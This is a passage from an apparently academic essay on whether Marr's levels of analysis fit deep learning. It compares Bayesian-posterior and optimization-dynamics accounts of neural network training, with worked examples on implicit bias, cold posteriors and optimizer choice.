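Even for a single system, "level" can mean several things. The philosopher Craver, in *Levels*, recommends asking what the levels sort, what puts one item above another, and what puts two items on the same level. In his "levels of mechanisms", one activity is at a lower level than another if it is a relevant part of the other. For example, a rat's learning its way through a maze includes the formation of a map by the hippocampus, a brain region. Forming the map includes strengthening connections between certain cells, and that strengthening includes the activity of particular receptor molecules. Such levels are local. It makes no sense to ask whether the hippocampus is at a higher level than a piece of the kidney, since neither is part of the other.

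Marr's levels are different descriptions of the same system, not descriptions of a whole and its parts. A toothed wheel is part of a cash register, and its turning is part of the register's adding. But carrying digits from column to column is how the machine computes the sum, not a smaller activity within that computation. Bechtel and Shagrir (2015), in *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis*, draw the same distinction between levels of organization, which relate wholes to parts, and levels of analysis, which are different perspectives on one mechanism.

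The digit classifier has both levels of mechanism and Marr's levels. The loop unit is part of the network, and multiplying one pixel's brightness by a weight is part of what the loop unit does. We can ask Marr's questions at each of these levels of mechanism. For example, the loop unit signals a closed loop in the upper half of the picture, which helps to separate an 8 from a 3. It detects the loop by adding up weighted brightness values, and a chip carries out the arithmetic.

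Levels of mechanism also explain why architecture moved between levels in Hamrick and Mohamed's analysis. The convolutional network is a component of the deep Q-network, so the way it works is an implementation detail to someone studying the whole system but the algorithm to someone studying the component. A network is likewise a component of the learner during training, because at every step the learner runs the current network on a batch of examples to measure its errors. The network becomes a separate system only when training ends.

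In *Marr's Three Levels*, the philosopher McClamrock (1991) turns this into a general criticism. He argues that moving from one of Marr's levels to the next combines two changes that can occur separately. The first is a change of grain, which breaks an activity into smaller steps. The second is a change of context, which describes a part by its own properties alone instead of its role in the larger system. Context can change while grain stays the same, as it does between assembly language and machine language. Machine language consists of the raw numbers that a processor acts on, and assembly language replaces them, almost line by line, with readable abbreviations. The same number may be a command at one point in a program and a piece of data at another, and only the assembly version shows which. In the digit classifier, "this unit's output is positive" and "this unit has detected a loop"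 describe one event at one grain, but only the second description depends on which pictures switch the unit on and what later weights do with its output.

McClamrock concludes that the number of levels of organization in a system is a matter for empirical research, and that we can ask three kinds of question at each level: about the structure itself, about what its parts contribute to the whole, and about how its basic operations work. On this view, implementation need not be physical. One program can run on top of another, as when a game runs on an emulator of an old console. This helps make sense of why Ku and colleagues put artificial neurons at the implementational level, even though these are software.

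McClamrock applies the point to a 1985 dispute. The psychologist Donald Broadbent argued that standard psychological theories were at the algorithmic level and that the neural network models of James McClelland and David Rumelhart merely implemented them. McClelland and Rumelhart replied that their models were also algorithmic and therefore competed directly with the standard theories. McClamrock sees no reason to argue over a single algorithmic level when a system may have several.

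He still thinks a higher-level theory is acceptable only if it comes close enough to what the system really does. This approximation condition applies however many levels there are.

Grain and context are also distinct in theories of learning. Suppose a researcher trains 1,000 classifiers and records only that 800 of them label the smudged 3 an 8. This record is coarser than any theory of training dynamics because it omits every weight update. But it doesn't explain why 8 would be a sensible answer given the training pictures, so it lacks the "why" that Marr required of a computational theory. A Bayesian-posterior account offers both a coarser description and a reason, but it could succeed at one and fail at the other. For example, it could predict the frequencies correctly from a prior that makes no sense for handwriting.

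### Physics, biology and psychology

Simon and colleagues compare learning mechanics to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology, which suggests yet another set of levels. They add a third field, which they call the psychology of deep learning, for research on a model's capabilities, personality and goals. In a footnote, they describe the three as roughly analogous to Marr's levels. This would make psychology the study of what a model computes, interpretability the study of how it does so, and learning mechanics the study of the physical implementation. The compatibility argument, however, puts optimization dynamics at the algorithmic level. The two differ because the footnote treats deep learning as one system, whereas gradient descent is the learner's algorithm, not the trained network's.

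Physics is a lower level than biology partly because organisms are made of atoms. Learning mechanics isn't lower than interpretability in that sense, because a circuit contains weights but not the training steps that change them. Learning mechanics also doesn't always describe a network in finer detail. For example, the loss on new data is one number for a whole network, while a theory of the loop unit is much more detailed.

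The two fields differ in the kind of description they use. Learning mechanics aims for exact quantities, and Simon and colleagues accept that it will not answer questions about meaning by itself. They note that it is hard to write a mathematical function that tells dogs from cats by their pixels. Interpretability works with meanings such as "loop", but so far has few quantitative laws. In McClamrock's terms, this is mainly a difference of context.

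They also suggest that training may explain a network's internal mechanisms as evolution explains the features of organisms. This comparison fits the relation between the fields better. Evolution produced the bird's wing, but it is neither a part of the wing nor the physical realization of flight. Training likewise produced the loop unit, so the relation between the table's two columns is historical rather than one of level.

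Lillicrap and Kording had earlier warned against a different comparison with physics, between brains and gases. Temperature and pressure summarize a gas well because its atoms are interchangeable and soon lose any trace of their past. Each cell in a brain may be unique, and experience may affect it for a lifetime. They therefore doubt that a short summary of a brain's computations could do what the brain does. The objection is weaker against learning mechanics, which needs regularities in training, not a working summary of what a network has learned. For example, the loss of large models falls predictably as engineers add data and computing power. This can hold even if nobody can briefly describe what the models have learned.

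The fields are not related as Marr's levels are, so premise 2 does not rule out conflict between them. Simon and colleagues want learning mechanics to test several assumptions of interpretability, including that a feature or circuit sits in an identifiable part of the network (locality), that features correspond to directions in the space of the network's activity, and that only a few features matter for any given input. If learning mechanics proved that training on handwritten digits spreads every feature across all 100 hidden units, the explanation of the smudged 3 in terms of a loop unit would be wrong.

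They also say that singular learning theory, which studies Bayesian inference in models such as neural networks, has the same goal as learning mechanics but uses different tools. On that view, a Bayesian theory and a theory of dynamics could be complementary or competing explanations of the same thing.

### Whether the scheme is worth keeping

Pillow doubts that Marr's levels are a good way to sort research. Besides the lack of separation between the levels, he has two complaints. The first is that Marr favored the computational level. Starting there has worked for some fairly simple problems. In 1948, Lloyd Jeffress proposed that animals locate a sound by comparing when it reaches each ear, using nerve fibers that delay the signal by different amounts. Decades later, researchers found evidence of such circuits in owls. For object recognition, Pillow argues, the same strategy led Marr to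 procedures that turned out to be dead ends. Learning algorithms that use large datasets overtook them, and Pillow doesn't think this approach fits neatly into the three levels.

Pillow also complains that the levels are arbitrary. His example is recurrent neural networks, which feed their activity back into themselves and which neuroscientists use as models of the brain. Some researchers put them at the computational level, but Pillow thinks one could argue for any of the three. In his experience, these debates do not produce meaningful answers.

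Pillow does not dismiss the scheme altogether. He credits Marr's book with encouraging theoretical work on vision, and he urges anyone new to the levels to read Lengyel's case for them in *Marr's three levels of analysis are useful as a framework for neuroscience* with an open mind. The two had debated the subject at a 2019 symposium on Marr's legacy.

Bechtel and Shagrir offer their own detailed defense. Their main example is a group of brainstem cells that helps to control the eyes. The cells receive signals about how fast the eye is moving and produce signals about where it should be. An eye that turns at 20 degrees per second for half a second ends up 10 degrees away, so the right calculation is to add up velocity over time, or integrate it. Even a complete description of the cells would not explain why they integrate instead of, say, multiplying. To explain that, we have to look at how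 eyes move. The algorithmic level also adds something, because it describes organization that different systems can share. For example, two genes that each suppress the other can form a switch that stays on or off, and quite different parts organized in the same way can form one too. A description of only the molecules in one cell would leave out what these switches have in common.

This defense answers part of Pillow's second complaint. If the levels are kinds of question, we should expect to be able to ask all three about a recurrent network, and it is a mistake to assign the network itself to one level. But this answer complicates the compatibility argument, because calling a theory "Bayesian" or "mechanistic" does not show which question it answers, or about which system. Premise 1 therefore needs to be checked separately for each theory.

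The complaint about favoritism is a weaker objection, because the compatibility argument is not about where research should begin. Pillow's remark about learning from large datasets is more relevant. Engineers who train a network specify the learner's problem exactly, as a loss, but they do not have to understand the problem that the trained network solves. Deep learning fits Marr's scheme awkwardly partly because it can succeed even when the table's cell for that second problem is empty.

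Pillow prefers to divide models into descriptive ones, which capture patterns in data, and normative ones, which specify what would be best for some purpose. The Bayesian-posterior account could be normative, specifying what a learner ought to conclude from 5,000 labeled pictures, or descriptive, predicting how often real training will produce a network that classifies the smudged 3 as an 8.

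## The Bayesian posterior as a computational-level account

The normative and descriptive versions of the Bayesian-posterior account use the same mathematics. A prior over weights determines a prior over functions, which is then updated on the data.

### From weights to functions

Suppose a fire alarm has a smoke sensor and a heat sensor, each of which reads 0 or 1. The alarm multiplies the readings by weights w₁ and w₂, adds a constant b, and sounds if the total is positive. Suppose also that w₁, w₂ and b are each equally likely to be 1 or −1. The eight possible settings of these numbers produce only six different functions. Three settings produce the function that never sounds the alarm, and each of the other five functions comes from a single setting. Before any data, the function that never sounds the alarm therefore has probability 3/8, and each of the other functions has probability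 1/8.

Now we add one training example, in which there is no smoke or heat and the alarm should stay silent. This rules out the four settings in which b is 1. Of the remaining four, three give an alarm that never sounds, and one gives an alarm that sounds only when both sensors read 1. The posterior is 75% for the first alarm and 25% for the second.

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, give the general formulas. The parameter-function map M takes each setting of the weights θ to the function f_θ that the network then computes. If p(θ) is the distribution of the weights before training, the prior probability of a function is the total probability of all the settings that produce it:

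P(f) = ∫ 1[M(θ) = f] p(θ) dθ,

where 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. If the training labels contain no errors, the likelihood P(D | f) is 1 for a function that gets every label right and 0 for any other. Bayes' rule then gives

P(f | D) = P(D | f) P(f) / P(D).

P(D) is the total prior probability of the functions that fit the data. It is the same for every f, so these functions keep the proportions they had in the prior. The silent alarm was three times as probable as the other function that fits before the training example, and it still is afterwards.

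A real network can express too many functions to list, so Mingard and colleagues treat functions as the same if they give the same labels to a fixed test set of images. With two possible labels and 100 test images, this gives 2¹⁰⁰ possible functions. They find that the posterior probabilities of functions that fit the training data can differ by hundreds of orders of magnitude.

### A standard, a description or a mechanism

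These formulas can be read as three different claims about a learner. On the standard reading, the posterior is the conclusion a learner ought to reach, given a prior that expresses what is known about the problem. If training produces something else, the learner has fallen short, and the posterior is still the conclusion it ought to have reached.

The as-if reading treats the posterior as a prediction of how often training returns each function. Mingard and colleagues define P_SGD(f | D) as the probability that SGD, from random starting weights, arrives at f. It measures how large a share of the starting weights lead to f. The as-if reading holds that

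P_SGD(f | D) ≈ P(f | D),

and Mingard and colleagues report close agreement for several kinds of network.

The sampling reading is a claim about procedure, namely that the steps of training draw a sample from the posterior. The simplest such procedure picks weights at random, discards them if they mislabel any training picture, and tries again. It samples from the posterior exactly, but would take far too long with 5,000 pictures. SGD works differently, though its random batches add noise to the path of the weights. Griffiths, Dasgupta and Grant mention research that describes SGD as approximate Bayesian inference.

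Only the standard reading is plainly computational in Marr's sense, because it specifies a problem and explains why a certain answer is right. The as-if reading relates the learner's inputs to its outputs, which covers Marr's "what" but not his "why". The sampling reading belongs at the algorithmic level.

The as-if and sampling readings can also be true when the posterior is not a standard for doing the task well. For example, a workshop could build fire alarms by tossing a coin for each weight and discarding any alarm that goes off in an empty room. Both readings are exactly true of this workshop, but about 75% of the alarms it sells will never sound, even in a fire.

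### What good predictions show about mechanism

Cognitive scientists have had a similar debate about Bayesian models of the mind. *How does Bayesian reverse-engineering work?* (Zednik and Jäkel, 2014) contrasts realists, who think that the mathematics of a successful model reflects how the brain works, with instrumentalists, who use the model only to describe and predict behavior. Realists mainly argue that the success of these models would otherwise be a miracle. If people combine sight and touch almost as well as Bayes' rule allows, for instance, realists conclude that their neurons probably represent probabilities and combine them by that rule.

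*Bayesian reverse-engineering considered as a research strategy for cognitive science*, by Zednik and Jäkel, gives an example that shows why this inference is weak. People sort bars into two equally common categories. Bars in category A average 10 cm and bars in category B average 12 cm, both with a standard deviation of 1 cm. By Bayes' rule, an 11 cm bar is equally likely to belong to either category, so the best policy is to answer A for anything shorter and B for anything longer. Someone who compared each bar with an 11 cm stick would give the same answers without representing any probabilities. Similarly, evidence for the as-if reading of network training is not enough to establish the sampling reading. In *Being Realist about Bayes, and the Predictive Processing Theory of Mind*, Colombo, Elkin and Hartmann (2018) also reject realism, because they argue that the Bayesian approach is no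 simpler, more unifying or more rational than its alternatives.

Instrumentalism avoids this mistake but explains less. Zednik and Jäkel point out that a description of a behavior can predict it well without explaining it. Adding that the behavior is optimal does little to help. They quote the philosopher David Danks, who wrote in 2008 that people might act optimally "because of historical accident, or because there are no other options". Optimality explains a behavior only if it played some part in how the behavior came about.

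The loss meets this condition because each training step changes the weights in the direction that lowers it. Agreement with the posterior generally does not, because nothing in ordinary training corrects a network for departing from the posterior. If most of the weight settings that fit the data compute the same function, training may find that function simply because the alternatives are rare. The network would then learn as if by Bayesian inference, but not because Bayesian inference is the best way to learn.

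Zednik and Jäkel prefer a third position, that Bayesian models are useful because they suggest procedures to test. For example, psychologists who modeled how people form categories borrowed three approximate methods from artificial intelligence and statistics and compared each with experimental data. Particle filtering, which tracks a limited sample of hypotheses as examples arrive, matched the data best. For networks, the posterior similarly gives researchers a reason to test whether SGD acts as a sampler.

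### Where the prior comes from

Marr derived addition from facts about shopping, and a computational theory of digit recognition should likewise derive its prior from facts about handwriting. Psychologists have sometimes managed to derive priors this way. Zednik and Jäkel describe a study that used a laser scanner to measure the distances to objects in everyday scenes. Some well-known spatial illusions turned out to make sense for an observer adapted to those distances.

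The fire alarm's prior has no such source, and the manufacturer can change it by changing the wiring, without learning anything new about fires. Suppose the manufacturer fixes b at −½ and leaves the two weights random. Only one of the four remaining settings produces an alarm that never sounds, so the same training example now gives the silent alarm a posterior probability of 25%, down from 75%.

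A real network's prior likewise comes from its architecture and starting weights. According to Mingard and colleagues, earlier research found that the exact distribution of the starting weights makes little difference, within reason, for networks with the same kind of hidden unit as the digit classifier. This suggests that most of the prior comes from the architecture. Theorists therefore derive part of the supposedly computational theory from the machinery, whereas Marr thought that such a theory depends almost entirely on the task. A posterior built on the architecture's prior describes what a particular machine would infer, but we need a further argument to show that this prior suits the task.

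Mingard and colleagues suggest that the prior suits the world because networks with random weights are strongly biased toward simple functions, roughly those with short descriptions, and many of the processes that people model with networks are also simple. If both claims are right, the prior suits the world much as Marr's edge detector suits a world in which sudden changes in brightness tend to mark the boundaries of objects. But the second claim is about data, so researchers would have to study handwriting to test it for the digit classifier. The claim is false for some data, such as photographs with random labels. Mingard and colleagues recount that networks can memorize these photographs but then generalize poorly, because there is no simple pattern to find.

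Rehder (2011), in *Taking the rationality out of probabilistic models*, separates models whose assumptions come from the environment from those whose assumptions researchers have induced. He argues that the second kind needs other support, such as successful new predictions or success on dissimilar tasks. Some priors for networks are also induced. For example, Griffiths, Dasgupta and Grant mention a project that inferred the biases of networks using a Bayesian model of how people learn functions. A prior calculated from the architecture and starting weights comes from neither the environment nor the learner's behavior. This makes it weaker as a standard of inference but more useful as a description of the network, since researchers can calculate it before training.

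### Whether some prior fits any behavior

Fixing a prior in advance addresses critics' objection that Bayesian modelers can choose a prior to fit almost any result. Bowers and Davis give the example of speed perception in *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience* (2012). Objects seem to move more slowly when contrast is low, and a Bayesian model explained this with a prior that favors slow movement. Its designers said they had no direct evidence for the prior. Later experiments found that at high speeds, low contrast can make objects seem faster. Two supporters of the approach answered that the model could also fit this result with a prior that rises again at high speeds.

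The assumed objective can be equally flexible. Goalkeepers facing a penalty kick would save more goals if they waited to see where the ball was going, but they usually jump early. According to one analysis, they are optimizing something else, which includes how bad they feel after conceding a goal without jumping. Bowers and Davis point out that if goalkeepers had waited, researchers using the same approach would have called that optimal too.

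In their reply, *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs (and What Those Beliefs Actually Are)*, Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2012) distinguish a framework from the models that researchers build with it. An experiment can refute a particular model, but researchers judge a framework by whether its models prove useful. They say the same is true of connectionism. Connectionists can choose an architecture, a learning algorithm, starting weights and training data, whereas Bayesians at least have to state their assumptions openly. They add that behavior is optimal only relative to a stated problem, so a Bayesian model is a hypothesis about which problem people are solving. Researchers who do want to show that people are optimal can measure the prior independently, as one study did by collecting the real distributions of various quantities and then testing people's predictions about them.

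Bowers and Davis (2012), in *Is That What Bayesians Believe?*, answer that they never said Bayesian models were more flexible than others. They object that a good fit is weak evidence for a particular prior, because a different prior and likelihood might fit just as well. The psychologists Matt Jones and Bradley Love had raised a similar concern in 2011, and more broadly criticized theories that neglect mechanism. Zednik and Jäkel think research on mechanisms can help, because if two priors fit behavior equally well but suggest different procedures, experiments on those procedures can favor one of them.

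For neural networks, we can state exactly how far the objection goes. With a single training set, it succeeds completely. Whatever functions SGD returns, as long as they fit the data, a theorist can use their observed frequencies as the prior, and the posterior will match perfectly. But two training sets can refute the theory. With error-free labels, data only eliminate functions, so any two functions f and g that fit the data must satisfy

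P(f | D) / P(g | D) = P(f) / P(g).

Suppose that networks trained on 5,000 pictures learn f three times as often as g, and that both functions also label another 1,000 pictures correctly. On the as-if reading, networks trained on all 6,000 should still learn f three times as often as g. If they instead learn the two equally often, no fixed prior can fit both results. A prior calculated from the architecture must also predict the three-to-one ratio itself.

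### A prediction from the training objective

As Ku and colleagues explain, McCoy and co-authors used a Bayesian analysis of next-token prediction to argue that language models should do better when the correct answer is a probable piece of text, even if the task has nothing to do with probability. Consistent with this prediction, GPT-4 is far better at counting the letters in lists of 30 than in lists of 29.

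A simplified calculation shows how such an error could arise. Suppose a list has 29 letters and the network's imperfect reading of it favors 29 over 30 by two to one. If 30 is five times as common in text, Bayes' rule gives odds of five to two for 30, so the network gives the wrong answer with 71% confidence.

The prior in this calculation is easier to justify than one that comes from an architecture, because it reflects the model's training text and researchers can measure how common a number is without using the model. However, it is a prior over a trained network's answers, whereas P(f) is a prior over the functions a learner might return. The result therefore supports Bayesian analysis of trained networks but does not show whether training itself approximates a posterior.

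GPT-4's scores are out of date and don't show how well current models count. A model's performance can also depend heavily on how it reaches its answer. Ku and colleagues report that on a different task, choosing between gambles, language models were almost completely rational when they wrote out their reasoning first, but noisy when they didn't. They also report that GPT-4's probabilities for an event happening and not happening systematically failed to add up to 100%. On the standard reading, a theory at a lower level should explain this error. The error would count directly against a claim that the network's stated probabilities come from exact Bayesian inference.

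### Cold posteriors

In 2020, an experiment cast doubt on whether the posterior is even a good way to make predictions. Wenzel and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, sampled weights from the posteriors of popular networks and averaged the predictions of the sampled networks. These averages were systematically worse than the predictions of simpler methods, including a single network trained by SGD. They got much better results, for example from an image classifier called ResNet-20, by "cooling" the posterior, which means replacing it with

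p(θ | D)^(1/T), rescaled to sum to one,

with a temperature T well below 1. At T = 1, this is the ordinary posterior. At T = ½, a setting that was three times as probable as another becomes nine times as probable. Cooling therefore concentrates probability on the best settings and understates the uncertainty that Bayes' rule prescribes.

In the earlier example of a one-weight network, the posterior was a bell curve centered on 2.4 with a standard deviation of 0.45. Cooling it to T = ¼ leaves the center at 2.4 but halves the standard deviation to 0.22. A related technique, tempering, applies the exponent to the likelihood alone. At the same temperature, it moves the center to 2.82, closer to 3, the value that fits the data exactly.

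One of several proposed explanations for the cold posterior effect is data augmentation, the practice of adding shifted or mirrored copies of the training pictures. A mirrored picture is not independent evidence, so augmentation makes it unclear what the likelihood should be. Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, call augmentation the key factor. When they turned it off, the effect disappeared. At T = 1, the kinds of network Wenzel and colleagues had used did better than SGD, and a film-review classifier also beat an ensemble of 50 separately trained networks.

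Another explanation is curation. If the people who build a dataset leave out ambiguous pictures, the remaining labels are more reliable than an ordinary likelihood assumes. A poorly chosen prior could also be responsible. In *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior in the Cold Posterior Effect*, Noci and colleagues (2021) reproduced the effect with curation alone, augmentation alone and a poor prior alone. *Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes* (2022) notes that it has been hard to identify when the effect arises, and that priors that depend on the data seem to weaken it in smaller models but strengthen it in larger ones. *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) cites work that treats the effect as a sign of underfitting, in which the posterior fits the training data too loosely.

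These findings do little to weaken the standard reading, because the posterior is ideal only if the prior and likelihood are right. They weaken the as-if reading more. Averaging the predictions of many networks never gives a worse cross-entropy than the average of their individual cross-entropies. So if the posterior average has a worse cross-entropy than a typical SGD network, networks drawn from the posterior also do worse on average, and SGD cannot be returning the same functions with the same frequencies. Temperature also gives theorists another parameter to adjust, and if they choose T after seeing which functions SGD returns, a good match is weaker evidence for the theory.

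Researchers still use cooling, though its importance depends on the setting. *Parameter Expanded Stochastic Gradient Markov Chain Monte Carlo* (2025) sets the temperature T to 0.01 in its experiments with augmented images, because augmentation can make the likelihood inaccurate. *Priors Matter* (2025) cites a proof that tempering makes no difference to predictions under several conditions, including a large sample.

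Cooling may help partly because it corrects errors in how researchers approximate the posterior. *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (2026) studies a common approximation that treats the weights as independent. For posteriors shaped like a bell curve in many dimensions, this approximation can make predictions too uncertain, and a suitable low temperature can restore the predictions of the exact posterior at T = 1. In such cases, the success of cooling is not evidence against the exact posterior.

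## Optimization dynamics as an algorithmic-level account

The designer of a cash register first decides that it should add, and the choice of procedure then affects only how quickly it reaches the total. If training worked this way, the optimization-dynamics account would explain how a learner arrives at a function already specified at the computational level.

But the problem that engineers give a learner, reducing the loss on the training data, can usually be solved by more than one function. The digit classifier is overparameterized, meaning it has more weights than its 5,000 pictures can determine. Two training methods can both reduce the loss to its minimum and still produce classifiers that label the smudged 3 differently. The method then determines part of what the network computes, as well as how training gets there. A model with two weights is enough to show this implicit bias.

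### One example, two answers

Suppose a linear model multiplies its two inputs by the weights w₁ and w₂ and adds the results. Its one training example has inputs (1, 2) and target 2. Any weights with w₁ + 2w₂ = 2 fit this example perfectly. These weights form a line that includes (2, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.8).

Gradient descent starts from (0, 0). Because the second input is twice as large as the first, every step changes w₂ twice as much as w₁. With η = 0.05, the weights move to (0.2, 0.4), then (0.3, 0.6), then (0.35, 0.7), and converge to (0.4, 0.8). This is the point on the line with the smallest ordinary distance from zero, √(w₁² + w₂²).

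Bayesian inference gives the same answer. Suppose each weight has a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1, and the target contains almost no noise. The example then confines the posterior to the line, where it is a normal distribution centered on (0.4, 0.8). For a new input of (1, 0), gradient descent and the posterior mean both predict 0.4.

The match extends to the posterior's spread. Bartolomaeus and Rauhut (2026) prove in *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep Linear Diagonal Networks* that in a plain linear model, gradient descent ends at the solution nearest to its starting point. If we draw many starting points from the prior, the endpoints therefore follow the posterior distribution exactly along the line, so this learner satisfies the approximation condition perfectly.

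Now we write each weight as a difference of two squares, wᵢ = uᵢ² − vᵢ², and train the u's and v's instead. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, analyzed this model, a simple kind of diagonal network. It can compute exactly the same functions as the plain model. If every u and v starts at the same value α, both w's start at zero, as before. The data, the loss and the use of gradient descent also stay the same, but the result depends on α (with very small steps):

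| Starting value α | Final weights (w₁, w₂) | Prediction for (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.394, 0.803) | 0.394 |
| 0.1 | (0.097, 0.952) | 0.097 |
| 0.01 | (0.010, 0.995) | 0.010 |

As α shrinks, the weights approach (0, 1), the sparse solution, which ignores the first input altogether.

This happens because the slope of the loss with respect to u is proportional to u. Each step changes u by a percentage of its current size, like compound interest, and the larger second input gives u₂ twice the growth rate of u₁. To fit the example from a start of 0.01, u₂ has to grow about a hundredfold, to 1. In the same time u₁ grows only tenfold, to 0.1, and its square adds only 0.01 to w₁. From a start of 1, the u's need to grow only to about 1.10 and 1.22, which leaves little time for compounding, so the model behaves much like the plain one.

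Woodworth and colleagues proved that, of all the weights that fit the data, gradient descent with very small steps reaches those that minimize

Q(w) = α² Σ q(wᵢ/α²), where q(z) = 2 − √(4 + z²) + z · arcsinh(z/2).

Q ranks solutions by their Euclidean length when α is large and by the sum of the weights' absolute values when α is very small. That sum is 1.2 for (0.4, 0.8) and 1 for (0, 1).

The difference can determine whether a model generalizes. If only a few of many inputs matter, the number of examples needed grows with the logarithm of the number of inputs for the solution with the smallest sum, but in proportion to the number of inputs for the shortest solution. In experiments with deep nonlinear networks, Woodworth and colleagues found that standard starting weights lie right at the boundary between the two behaviors.

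### Whether another prior restores the match

The example does not by itself refute the Bayesian-posterior account, because that account takes its prior from the parameter-function map, which the squares have changed. If we draw the u's and v's from normal distributions with mean zero and standard deviation 0.1, the prior over w has a sharp peak at zero, and the posterior mean moves to about (0.013, 0.993). The Bayesian theory therefore correctly predicts a sparse solution, but it underestimates w₁, which gradient descent from the same random starts typically leaves at about 0.07. Both values of w₁ approach zero as the starting scale shrinks, but the posterior mean shrinks in proportion to the square of the scale, and the gradient descent value only in proportion to the scale.

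A theorist could also work backwards, choosing a prior to match gradient descent's answer. A Laplace prior, whose probability falls off exponentially with the sum of absolute values, puts the posterior's peak at (0, 1). But with a scale of 1, its posterior mean is about (0.58, 0.71), which is farther from (0, 1) than the plain model's answer. A prior proportional to e^(−Q(w)) does better because its posterior peaks at gradient descent's answer for every dataset the model can fit. But only the peak matches, and nobody could have written down this prior without first analyzing the training.

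Q doesn't come from a simple preference for small weights, although that would be a more natural source for such a prior. Woodworth and colleagues tested whether gradient descent picks the solution for which the u's and v's travel the shortest distance. That rule agrees with Q when α is very large or very small, but not in between. With cubes in place of squares, it fails even for tiny α. For example, one solution might have a single weight of 1 and another two weights of 0.45. Gradient descent from a tiny start favors the second, whose weights sum to 0.9, whereas a penalty on the squared u's and v's favors the first.

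Changing the learning rule alone can also produce the whole effect. If we keep the plain weights but multiply the step for each one by 4√(wᵢ² + 4α⁴), larger weights move faster, and with very small steps the weights follow exactly the same path as in the model with squares. In *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) make a similar point about Power-propagation, a method that raises each weight to a power so that many weights stay near zero. They argue that an equivalent change to the optimizer would have the same effect, and that no ordinary penalty added to the loss could.

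This is a problem for any prior that comes from the architecture, because the two learners pass through the same functions in the same order but have different priors. The modified learning rule doesn't change the plain model's parameter-function map, so a Gaussian prior on its weights still predicts 0.4 for the input (1, 0). The prior for the model with squares gives a prediction close to zero.

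### When no fixed prior will do

For some networks, even a prior chosen with full knowledge of the training cannot match. Vardi and Shamir (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in ReLU Networks with the Square Loss*, studied a single ReLU, the kind of unit in the digit classifier's hidden layer, which outputs zero when its weighted sum is negative. In one of their examples, the unit has three weights and three training examples:

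- (3, −1, 0) should give 16.
- (4, 2, 0) should give 18.
- (0, γ, γ) should give 0, where γ is a number we can choose.

For any positive γ, the weights that fit are (5, −1, s) with s no greater than 1, so changing γ from 1 to 5 does not change which weights fit. But gradient descent from zero ends with s at about −0.04 when γ is 1 and about −0.21 when γ is 5. On the new input (0, 0, −1), the unit with γ = 1 outputs 0.04 and the unit with γ = 5 outputs 0.21.

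The difference comes from the path the weights take during training. Early on, the second weight is positive, so the third example switches the unit on, and training lowers the third weight to correct the error. Later the second weight turns negative, the third example no longer switches the unit on, and the third weight stops moving. With a larger γ, the third weight falls further before that happens.

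Both datasets rule out the same settings of the weights, so any fixed prior gives the same posterior for both and therefore cannot match both results. More generally, Vardi and Shamir proved that no function of the weights alone captures which solution gradient descent reaches, except one that gives all nonzero weights the same value. They also found an approximate rule: if gradient descent fits the data, its solution is at most twice as long as the shortest one.

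Similar approximations hold for some larger networks. *Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks on Orthogonal Data* (2026) concerns training examples at right angles to each other. Earlier work had shown that gradient descent from tiny weights finds the shortest solution under a condition that is realistic only if the number of hidden units grows exponentially with the number of examples. With fewer units, gradient descent usually misses the shortest solution, but the paper proves that the solution it finds is longer by at most a constant factor.

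### Step size, noise and the choice of optimizer

Woodworth and colleagues' formula assumes infinitely small steps. In the plain two-weight model, step size makes no difference as long as training converges. In the model with squares and α = 0.1, steps of η = 0.05 lead to about (0.13, 0.94) instead of the formula's (0.10, 0.95). Larger steps weaken the compounding. If a single step multiplies u₁ by 1.4, it multiplies u₂ by 1.8, whereas many tiny steps that together multiply u₁ by 1.4 would multiply u₂ by 1.4², or 1.96.

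Bartolomaeus and Rauhut showed that, for diagonal networks of any depth, training with finite steps ends where training with infinitely small steps would have ended from a different starting point. This shift in starting point shrinks to zero with the step size, but its exact value depends on every step of the path. They proved a similar result for SGD, where the random batches also change the path.

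Researchers disagree about how much this randomness matters. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (Corlouer, Semler and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence on both sides. In diagonal networks, noise leads to sparser solutions. But when other researchers trained convolutional networks and transformers on fresh data at every step, switching from high to low noise partway through led to the same solution as low noise throughout.

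Changing the optimizer can have a larger effect. Adam, the standard optimizer for many kinds of network, divides each weight's gradient by a measure of its recent size, so weights with steep and shallow slopes move at similar speeds. In the plain two-weight model, Adam moves both weights equally and stops at (⅔, ⅔), which predicts 0.67 for the input (1, 0). The architecture, starting weights, data and loss are the same as for gradient descent, so the posterior is also the same, and its mean prediction cannot be both 0.4 and 0.67.

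Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The Rich and the Simple*, found a similar difference in networks with one hidden layer. The networks had to separate two classes of points in a plane, one in a single cluster on the left and the other in two clusters on the right, one above the other. The ideal boundary bends around the left cluster. Gradient descent learned a straight boundary that used only the horizontal coordinate, while Adam learned a bent one closer to the ideal. They also proved that this difference occurs under simplified conditions, including unlimited data and a version of Adam that uses only the sign of each gradient.

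The bias affects how networks handle misleading clues. Vasudeva and colleagues added a colored patch to pictures of handwritten digits, so that a network could use the patch as a shortcut to the label. When they reversed the relation between patch and label in the test pictures, networks trained with Adam did better than those trained with SGD. They do not conclude that Adam is always better, because a bias toward simple solutions can help when the test data resemble the training data.

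Pascanu and colleagues trained a network on the digits 0 and 1, then only on 2 and 3, and so on. With Adam, the network was accurate only on the last pair by the end. With Shampoo, an optimizer that also accounts for how changing one weight affects the slope of the loss for another, the network kept some accuracy on earlier pairs. They conclude that the architecture limits which functions a network can express, and the optimizer further limits which of those training can reach.

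Accuracy does not always reveal such differences. *Same Error, Different Function* (2026) reports that, on financial data with little predictable signal, networks trained with different optimizers had statistically indistinguishable test errors but had learned different functions.

### Learning in stages

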